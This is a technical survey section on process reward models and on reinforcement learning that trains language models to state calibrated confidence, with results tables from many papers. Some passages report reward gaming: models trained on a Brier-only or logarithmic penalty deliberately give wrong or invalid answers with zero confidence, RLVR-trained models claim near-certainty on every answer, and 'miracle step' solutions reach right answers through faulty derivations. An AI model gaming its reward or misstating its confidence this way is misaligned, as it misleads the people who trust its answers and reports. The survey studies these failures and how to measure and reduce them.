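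### Correct steps and promising steps

Consider the sum

$$\frac{1}{1\cdot 2}+\frac{1}{2\cdot 3}+\dots+\frac{1}{99\cdot 100}.$$

A short solution writes each term as 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so that everything cancels except 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. Suppose a model instead puts all 99 fractions over the common denominator 100!. That step is correct, but the model will probably make a mistake with the enormous numerators, so its success probability might be 0.05. In another attempt, the model finds the cancellation but writes the result as 1 − 1/99, which is wrong. If it then checks the pattern on the first two terms, it will find that they add up to 2/3, not the predicted 1/2, and it can fix the mistake. The success probability after this wrong step might be 0.7.

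*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) uses "process reward model" only for a model that scores whether a step is correct, and "value model" for one that estimates the probability of success from that step. Most papers use one name for both. The distinction matters because the probability of success depends on which model continues the solution, while the correctness of the step does not.

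The labelling rules in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) separate correctness from progress. Annotators marked a step as positive if it was correct and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) merges the two by defining a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Under that definition, the mistaken line 1 − 1/99 counts as correct if the model later corrects it and reaches a correct solution.

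Researchers also disagree about how to label erroneous steps that are later corrected in long chains of thought. The instructions in *OPV* (2025) count a step as correct if a later revision fixes it, while those in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) count it as incorrect. Two scorers could therefore give such steps opposite scores and each be well calibrated against its own labels.

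### Labels from people and labels from continuations

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise find the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. They stopped at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. For example, if a solver writes 16 − 3 = 12 in the egg problem, the next line, 12 − 4 = 8, is valid arithmetic on a wrong number. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes marking a later step as wrong if it builds on the error and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach.

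Even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Three experts labelled each solution in the ProcessBench benchmark, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Among the remaining faulty solutions, the first three experts had agreed on 66.7% of those from GSM8K but only 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The discarded solutions were probably the hardest to judge, so scorers may do better on ProcessBench than on unfiltered solutions.

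*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to label steps without human annotators. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many completions reach the reference answer. To find the first error, the method starts from the middle of the solution. If no completion succeeds from there, the error is probably in the first half, so the search continues there. A 16-step solution then takes about four rounds of completions instead of 16.

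These Monte Carlo labels measure the success probability, but researchers often use them as correctness labels. Zhang and colleagues counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded. Suppose a correct step in a hard problem has a success probability of 0.1. The chance that all eight continuations fail, and the step is labelled wrong, is 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%. A wrong step with the same success probability has a 57% chance of being labelled correct.

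Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of labels and tested how well each version found the first error in a solution. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one. The last column shows the accuracy when each version chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven test sets.

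| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A larger language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was best at finding errors and worst at choosing answers. The differences in the last column are small, and majority voting did better than all three scorers, at 66.2%. Still, the reversal makes sense, because a scorer that estimates success can choose a right answer without detecting a mistake that doesn't affect it. Keeping only the examples where the continuations and the larger model agreed about the first error removed about 60% of the data. A scorer trained on the remaining examples found errors about as well as one trained on all of the larger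 model's labels.

### What three successes in eight can tell

A Monte Carlo label is also a noisy estimate of the success probability. Suppose three of eight continuations succeed. If every success probability $p$ was equally plausible beforehand, the updated belief has a density proportional to

$$p^3(1-p)^5,$$

which is the Beta(4, 6) distribution. Its mean is 4/10 = 0.40, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.14 and 0.70. The same label could come from a step after which the model nearly always fails or from one after which it usually succeeds.

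If 12 of 32 continuations reach the correct final answer, the range for the success rate narrows to about 0.23 to 0.55, but this takes four times the compute. Even if eight of eight succeed, the lower limit is 0.66. No number of continuations can establish that the step itself is correct, because they estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer from that step.

### Scores that are too high

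In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared each step's score with how often continuations from that step succeeded. Their main scorer was the 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Zhang and colleagues released. Its scores were usually too high, especially on AIME problems. The table shows the ECE before and after a correction, for solutions by three of the six models they tested.

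| Solving model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Part of this overconfidence comes from treating a score for correctness as a forecast of success. Zhang and colleagues trained the scorer to recognize correct steps, so it should give a high score to a correct first step on an AIME problem, even if the solving model will fail later. The scorer also isn't told which model will continue the solution. If a strong model succeeds 70% of the time after a given step and a weak one 10% of the time, no single score can be right for both.

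Park and colleagues replaced the scorer's final layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability. They trained it on solutions to 500 MATH problems, with a loss that treats errors in the two directions differently. For quantile $\beta$, predicted value $\hat r$ and measured success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta = \beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

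With $\beta = 0.1$, a prediction 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for one 0.2 too low. Training therefore pushes the prediction down to a conservative value that the true rate should exceed about nine times in ten.

The correction worked better than standard methods that adjust all scores by one fixed rule, but the gain is smaller than the ECE figures suggest. Llama 3.2 1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a constant score near zero would also have a tiny ECE. When Park and colleagues gave every confidence bin equal weight, the calibration error for this model was still 0.13 after the correction. By that measure, the correction slightly increased Qwen2.5-Math 7B's calibration error on MATH-500, from 0.098 to 0.123.

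A reliable success probability can determine how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, that is 7 samples at $p = 0.5$ and 44 at $p = 0.1$. An overconfident scorer that gives 0.9 when the truth is 0.1 would request only two samples, which contain a right answer 19% of the time.

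Park and colleagues observed this failure with a limit of 64 samples. With uncorrected scores, the method drew about one sample per question, so accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. With the cautious 10% quantile, Qwen2.5-Math 7B reached 83.7% on MATH-500 with 23% of the samples, compared with 85.4% using all 64. On AIME, the method used over 90% of the samples for every model. The formula also assumes that the scorer can identify the right answer once the model produces it.

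*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates the quantiles with conditional optimal transport, which guarantees that a lower quantile never exceeds a higher one. This method improved calibration over Park and colleagues' approach when the original scorer already ranked solutions reliably.

### Scores with their own margin of error

A score of 0.4 might rest on strong evidence or be little more than a guess. BetaPRM, the model that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced, outputs a Beta distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. The mean is the estimated success probability, and the concentration determines how narrow the distribution is. Its standard deviation is

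$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

With a mean of 0.4, a concentration of 10 gives Beta(4, 6) and a standard deviation of 0.15, while a concentration of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.05. A step can have a success probability close to one half and still have a high concentration, because $\sigma$ measures doubt about the probability, not about the outcome.

During training, the model receives the number of successes instead of a single target ratio. If three of eight continuations succeed, the narrow distribution gives that count a probability of 27% and the wide one 21%, so training favours the narrow one. If seven succeed, the narrow distribution gives 1% and the wide one 3%, so training favours the wide one. The model can learn to predict narrow distributions only where its estimates tend to fit the counts.

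Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on problems with images, using 16 continuations per step. They then used it to choose among 16 solutions, penalizing highly uncertain steps. Across four versions of the scorer, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary process reward model. Stopping early when one solution was reliably ahead saved up to 34% of the tokens. These gains show that the uncertainty estimates are useful for selection, but not that their 95% ranges contain the true success probability 95% of the time.

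BetaPRM learns the success probability of the model that wrote the continuations, which may not be the model that uses the scores. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. If $r$ is the score, $q_1$ the success probability of the labelling model and $q_2$ that of the solving model, then

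$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

A score of 0.75 might be close to the labelling model's 0.70 but far above the solving model's 0.40. Most of the 0.35 error then comes from the change of model. In an experiment with a weak 2-billion-parameter solver, scores were too high even on familiar kinds of problems.

BayesianPRM, a method from Qiao and colleagues, trains several scorers and a network that estimates which of them is most reliable for a given step. It multiplies each scorer's weight by $e^{-r/\beta_2}$, where $r$ is the score that scorer gave and a smaller $\beta_2$ favours low scores more strongly. Suppose two equally reliable scorers give 0.8 and 0.4. With $\beta_2 = 0.5$, their weights become 0.31 and 0.69, and the combined score falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Qiao and colleagues report that the method estimates success more accurately than earlier methods. But the adjustment has no effect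 when the scorers agree, so if all of them give 0.8, the combined score stays at 0.8 however weak the solving model is.

### Judges that check each step

A general language model can also judge steps if a prompt asks whether each one contains an error. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, estimated when such a judge was likely to be wrong. They sampled ten written critiques of each step from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, grouped them by verdict, and used the entropy over the two verdicts as the uncertainty score. If the model accepts a step in eight critiques and rejects it in two, the entropy is about 0.50 nats.

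On 1,152 human-labelled steps from solutions to MATH problems, this entropy detected the judge's wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.680. A simpler score based on the similarity of the critiques' text reached 0.661. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.329, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.671. The new method's lead over the simpler score and the reversed P(True) is small. The judge was also weak. About 79% of its verdicts were correct, while accepting every step would have been right 89% of the time, because only 129 steps contained errors.

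Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, obtained much better results with a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. It outputs a probability for each possible verdict without writing a critique. They tested it on 16,548 steps from ProcessBench and used 100 labelled solutions to rescale the probabilities.

| Step scorer | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI judge, no labels | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.051 |
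| FuturixAI judge, 100 labels | 0.972 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Zhang and colleagues' process reward model, 100 labels | 0.954 | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Ordinary language model of similar size, 100 labels | 0.940 | 0.015 | 0.058 |

After correction, all three scorers had almost the same ECE, so a few labels can calibrate quite different scores. The new judge's advantage is in separating correct steps from wrong ones. Its Brier score is also well below the roughly 0.12 that a constant forecast would get if each faulty solution contributes one wrong step.

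A correction fitted on one set of problems may not fit a harder set. Agnihotri and Kapoor also asked the judge whether final answers were correct, and adjusted its probabilities with a correction fitted on MATH problems of mixed difficulty. On problems that a small Qwen model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

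The same experiment tested how step correctness relates to the probability of success. The small model restarted 800 failed solutions from just before and just after the step that the judge identified as the first error. Its success rate was 13.3% before that step and 6.9% after it. Including a random step instead barely changed the rate (9.1% before, 9.7% after). The judge was evidently finding damaging steps, although the model still recovered from some of them.

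### Combining step scores

The right way to turn step scores into one score for the solution depends on what the step scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole derivation is correct. In the earlier example of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, using only the last score would give 0.90 and ignore the doubtful middle step.

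The product of the step scores is too low when several scores reflect the same doubt. Suppose a scorer assigns an 80% probability that a solution has interpreted the problem correctly, and therefore gives 0.8 to each of three otherwise certain steps. The product is 0.51, but the derivation has an 80% chance of being correct. The minimum score is correct here, but it ignores how small independent risks compound over many steps.

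Success probabilities require a different rule, because each one already reflects the earlier steps. Suppose that the success probability in the egg problem is 0.80 after the first line, 0.97 after the second and 1 after the third, and that the answer is right. The last score is then accurate, but the product is 0.78 and the minimum is 0.80, because both still include uncertainty that the later lines resolved. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for scorers trained on continuations, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a language model.

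The last score is not a useful check on the derivation if the scorer judges only the answer. In four of the openly released scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that the final answer largely determined the result. The product and the minimum can score a solution too low when the model corrects a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that one wrong step does not necessarily invalidate a solution if the model can go back and correct itself. If the wrong line 1 − 1/99 gets a score of 0.02, the product and the minimum both give the repaired solution a score of at most 0.02.

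### Right answers from wrong derivations

A solution can also keep its mistakes and still end in the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been rewarded only for correct final answers. They sorted the faults into six kinds:

| Fault | Example | Count |
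|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
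| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the equation only at *n* = 1 and then used a miscalculation to argue that no other pair works.

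The model may have memorized some of these answers. When Mang and colleagues asked it for an answer without working, the correct one was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They think memorization probably contributed but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

Right answers more often come with faulty derivations as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, which used solutions from models available in 2024, the share of right answers with at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found a lower but still substantial rate in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult physics questions, where 24 of their 154 right answers (16%) contained a false step.

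Calibration on final answers counts a solution as a success even if its derivation is faulty. Suppose a model gives 100 olympiad answers, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated for the answers. But if 32% of the right answers have faulty derivations, only about 61 solutions are correct throughout, so the same confidence is 29 points too high for the derivations. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the answer, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to reuse the argument.

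Monte Carlo labels also miss errors that don't change the final answer, because continuations from those steps still reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on the ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on continuation labels identified the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the same model trained on human labels. Their best scorer, with 72 billion parameters, reached 58.1%.

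Judges that are given the correct answer can still miss false steps. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight language models as judges, with and without a reference answer. Having the answer raised the share of faulty solutions that the judges caught by 30 percentage points when the conclusion was wrong, but brought no improvement when the conclusion was right and a step was false. The judges were largely comparing conclusions. In a further test with seven of them, they flagged errors 66 percentage points less often when a solution's own wrong answer was presented as correct than when they had the true answer.

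### Why open-ended answers are harder to label

Monte Carlo labels need a final result that a program can check. For the egg problem, the program counts how many continuations end in 18. If a model is partway through an essay on the causes of a war, there is no single conclusion to count, so the probability of success depends on who grades the essay and by what standard.

Step correctness is also harder to define outside mathematics. If there are 16 eggs and three are eaten, anyone can check that 13 remain, whatever the solver does next. A sentence in an essay may be true but irrelevant, or reasonable only under an assumption that other experts reject. Short factual claims are easier to label, since an annotator can check whether STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, but that label doesn't show whether the claim follows from the previous sentence.

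Step labels depend on agreed premises, which even technical questions can lack. Yeadon and colleagues excluded a question on metal fatigue because the answer depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The reference solution used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. A solver who chose 10⁶ could reason correctly at every step and still be marked wrong, and every Monte Carlo label after that choice would count the difference in convention as an error.

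## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check a model's final answers and rewards only the right ones. Training can also use the same check to reward the model for accurately stating how likely its answer is to be right.

### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The reward doesn't depend on any confidence the model states.

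Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset, and then asked for its confidence. On three mathematical test sets, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26. The drop in ECE came from the higher accuracy, since the model was now stating nearly 100% confidence for every answer (accuracy and ECE added up to 0.99). Its AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. On five other datasets, most of them factual, accuracy rose less and ECE increased from 0.45 to 0.49.

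The model's solutions still contained signs of its errors. A second model, trained to read the solutions and predict which were right, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the mathematical tests.

### A reward that makes honesty pay

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If the model states a confidence $c$ and the outcome $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

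$$r = z - (c - z)^2.$$

A right answer given with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Any answer given with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as shown earlier, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is therefore highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the egg problem, if 18 has a 70% chance of being right, answering 18 with 70% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.49, while answering it with 100% confidence gives 0.40. Answering 26, which has a 20% chance of being right, with 20% confidence gives only 0.04.

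Without the correctness term, the model could get the highest reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its ECE was perfect.

A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem, although it also makes honest reporting optimal. The expected reward for an honest answer is then

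$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer pays more. In a simple task of predicting the next random draw from five options, a model trained with this penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. The Brier version made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse.

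Another approach gives the model half a point for answering "I don't know". This teaches it to judge whether its chance of being correct is above 50%, but not to distinguish 60% from 95%. After such training on HotpotQA, ECE was still 0.31.

### Results and transfer

Damani and colleagues trained separate models on Big-Math and on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of these questions kept both relevant passages, a third had one missing and a third had both missing. These are the results on tests similar to the training data:

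| Test and method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, RLVR with a second model judging | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

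With RLCR, the model's stated confidence was better than a constant forecast of its average accuracy. Its Brier scores were 0.17 on mathematics and 0.21 on HotpotQA, compared with about 0.20 and 0.24 for the constant forecast. But on mathematics, RLCR without the warm-up detected errors less well than the second model did. The comments it wrote about its own solutions were generic and seldom referred to particular steps. Adding the warm-up, in which the model first learned to imitate 500 more specific analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, closed the gap.

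Asking for an analysis of possible errors reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. On HotpotQA, asking the RLVR model for this analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

Trained confidence also transferred between mathematics and factual questions, in both directions:

| RLCR training | Test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
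|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 59.8% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 89.6% | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA | GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics | TriviaQA | 61.0% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics | SimpleQA | 12.0% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The model trained on HotpotQA separated right from wrong mathematical answers better than the model trained on mathematics did. However, the HotpotQA model also had longer instructions for analysing its uncertainty, and the two models made different errors, so this result doesn't show that factual questions are better training material.

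The level of confidence transferred less well than the ranking. On SimpleQA, the mathematics model was right 12% of the time, but its average confidence was about 66% if it was overconfident throughout. The HotpotQA model was 86.3% accurate on GSM8K, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.137 to its ECE. Its ECE was 0.20, which means that many of its confidences were too low. Both models seem to have partly kept the confidence level that suited their training questions.

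A low ECE on new questions can also be a coincidence. The RLVR model trained on HotpotQA was nearly always certain, and it happened to be right 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. This gave it an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR. But its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

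### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a reward combining correctness and calibration gives an overconfident model conflicting objectives. Correct solutions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making correct solutions more likely also raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

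Raising a model's accuracy can improve its calibration even if its average confidence also rises. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong, so its average confidence is 0.88. If training raises accuracy to 40% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 0.89. That is further above the original 30%, but the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy shrinks from 0.58 to 0.49. The proof that accuracy and calibration conflict treats accuracy as a fixed target while confidence changes, so it doesn't show that becoming more accurate makes calibration worse.

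The practical argument for separate rewards is that a single reward for the whole output mixes the signal for correctness with the signal for accurate confidence. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the solution tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for accurate confidence. The confidence target is a weighted average of the solution's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate over several solutions to the same problem. If six of eight solutions to the egg problem are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a right solution and 0.375 for a wrong one.

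They trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode off, and obtained these results for stated confidence:

| Test and method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correctness reward only | 88.0% | 0.475 | 0.105 |
| MATH-500, RLCR | 90.2% | 0.782 | 0.051 |
| MATH-500, DCPO | 90.2% | 0.861 | 0.049 |
| AIME 2024, correctness reward only | 40.0% | 0.556 | 0.515 |
| AIME 2024, RLCR | 32.8% | 0.823 | 0.224 |
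| AIME 2024, DCPO | 41.6% | 0.914 | 0.188 |
| AIME 2025, correctness reward only | 28.3% | 0.568 | 0.593 |
| AIME 2025, RLCR | 24.1% | 0.621 | 0.134 |
| AIME 2025, DCPO | 28.3% | 0.951 | 0.130 |

The model trained with DCPO clearly learned to detect errors, including on harder problems, although its ECE was still much higher on AIME than on MATH-500. One weakness is that DCPO penalizes the absolute rather than the squared difference between the model's confidence and the target. If the model can't distinguish the right egg solutions from the wrong ones among the eight, the confidence that minimizes this penalty is 0.875, although only 75% are right.

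With RLCR, accuracy on AIME 2024 falls by about two of the thirty problems. RLCR's reward may contribute to such losses because it gives only a weak incentive to improve on very hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward $p^2$, compared with 0.1 under RLVR.

Other experiments suggest that the loss in accuracy is avoidable. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on verbalized confidence priors, tested the same Qwen3-8B model and found that RLCR was more accurate than RLVR on AIME 2024 (59.5% against 52.9%) and slightly more accurate across eight mathematical tests. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a loss of only 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B but 7.4 points for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The loss evidently depends on the model and the training set-up.

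### Confidence values that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that a model states. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before training and found that fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. The models stated high confidence even for most of their wrong answers.

They show why this pattern persists. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $J$ the average reward. The push that training gives to the network's score $\eta_i$ for that value is

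$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 99% of the time and 0.30 the other 1%. Training's push towards 0.30 is then about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

During training with RLCR, DCPO and a third method, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from about 0.72 to between 0.64 and 0.68. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were adjusting their average confidence without learning to recognize errors. Their final tests suggest the problem is less severe, since RLCR raised average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 across eight mathematical test sets. The results may differ because the training procedure discards problems that the model always solves or always fails, and those problems make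 ranking easier.

The results also varied by benchmark. On MinervaMath, a harder benchmark than MATH-500, RLCR halved the original ECE of 0.48 but left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.62. Accuracy there was 39 points lower than on MATH-500, while average confidence was only 10 points lower.

To widen the range of stated confidences before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each training problem and replaced the confidences stated in them with targets like DCPO's. They selected 349 examples for each of 100 target values and trained the model to imitate them, using only the correct solutions to teach reasoning. RLCR then reached an AUROC of 0.73 and an ECE of 0.12 on MinervaMath, with the same accuracy as before.

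On AIME 2026, this preparation lowered ECE from 0.23 to 0.12, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92. Even without the preparation, the model could rank its answers to hard problems well, although its confidence was much too high.

On general questions, average AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713, a smaller gain than in mathematics, while ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18. ECE was still 0.36 on WebQuestions, a factual test. On the reading test DROP, the preparation improved AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76 but worsened ECE from 0.02 to 0.14. Without the preparation, ECE was low because DCPO's confidences clustered near its 83% accuracy.

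### Separate targets before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts reasoning, and the chance that its answer is right after it finishes. If six of eight attempts at the egg problem succeed, the target for the first estimate is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for the second is 1 if that attempt gives the correct answer, 18, and 0 otherwise.

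Training both confidence statements from the start failed because the one given before the answer varied little between attempts, so its reward had little influence. The researchers therefore trained the before-answer confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model. The results below are for the confidence stated after the answer. "Before-answer only" is a simplified version of CoCA, an earlier method that states its only confidence before reasoning.

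| Method | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Before-answer only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For the larger model, the before-answer method learned little more than its average accuracy of 82.8%. Its Brier score was 0.143, almost exactly what it would get by always forecasting that accuracy. CALIBER's Brier score was 0.115, well below that of a constant forecast. RLCR did about as well as CALIBER on the larger model, so the second confidence gave no clear benefit on familiar problems. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the same 1,000 problems were used to choose which version of each model to test.

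The advantage was clearer on other kinds of questions. Swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three general test sets for both models. With the correct targets, the larger model had an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.40 and its AUROC was 0.67. Its confidence scores still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but they averaged about 45%, while it answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

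### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee ask the model for one confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, and another in its answer, $c_a$. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward, equal to $\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2$ for a right answer and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}c_r^2$ for a wrong one. The first term penalizes a gap between the two confidences, and the second penalizes confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

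Honest reporting is no longer optimal under this reward. If both weights equal $\lambda$, the best confidence in an answer with a chance $p$ of being right is

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model does best by reporting 63% confidence when its chance of being correct is 70%. This incentive to report lower confidence can reduce ECE in an overconfident model even if the model doesn't learn to recognize its errors.

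Lee and Lee trained two Qwen models on Big-Math, with different outcomes:

| Model and test | RLCR: AUROC | RLCR: ECE | RL-ARC: AUROC | RL-ARC: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

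Qwen3-8B became better at ranking its answers by confidence, especially in mathematics. On non-mathematical questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved only in its overall level of confidence. Its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 47% confidence for every answer. The penalty on wrong answers produced this improvement. ECE was 0.15 with the penalty but without the agreement term, and 0.21 with the agreement term alone, which was no better than RLCR.

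### Training on the spread of sampled answers

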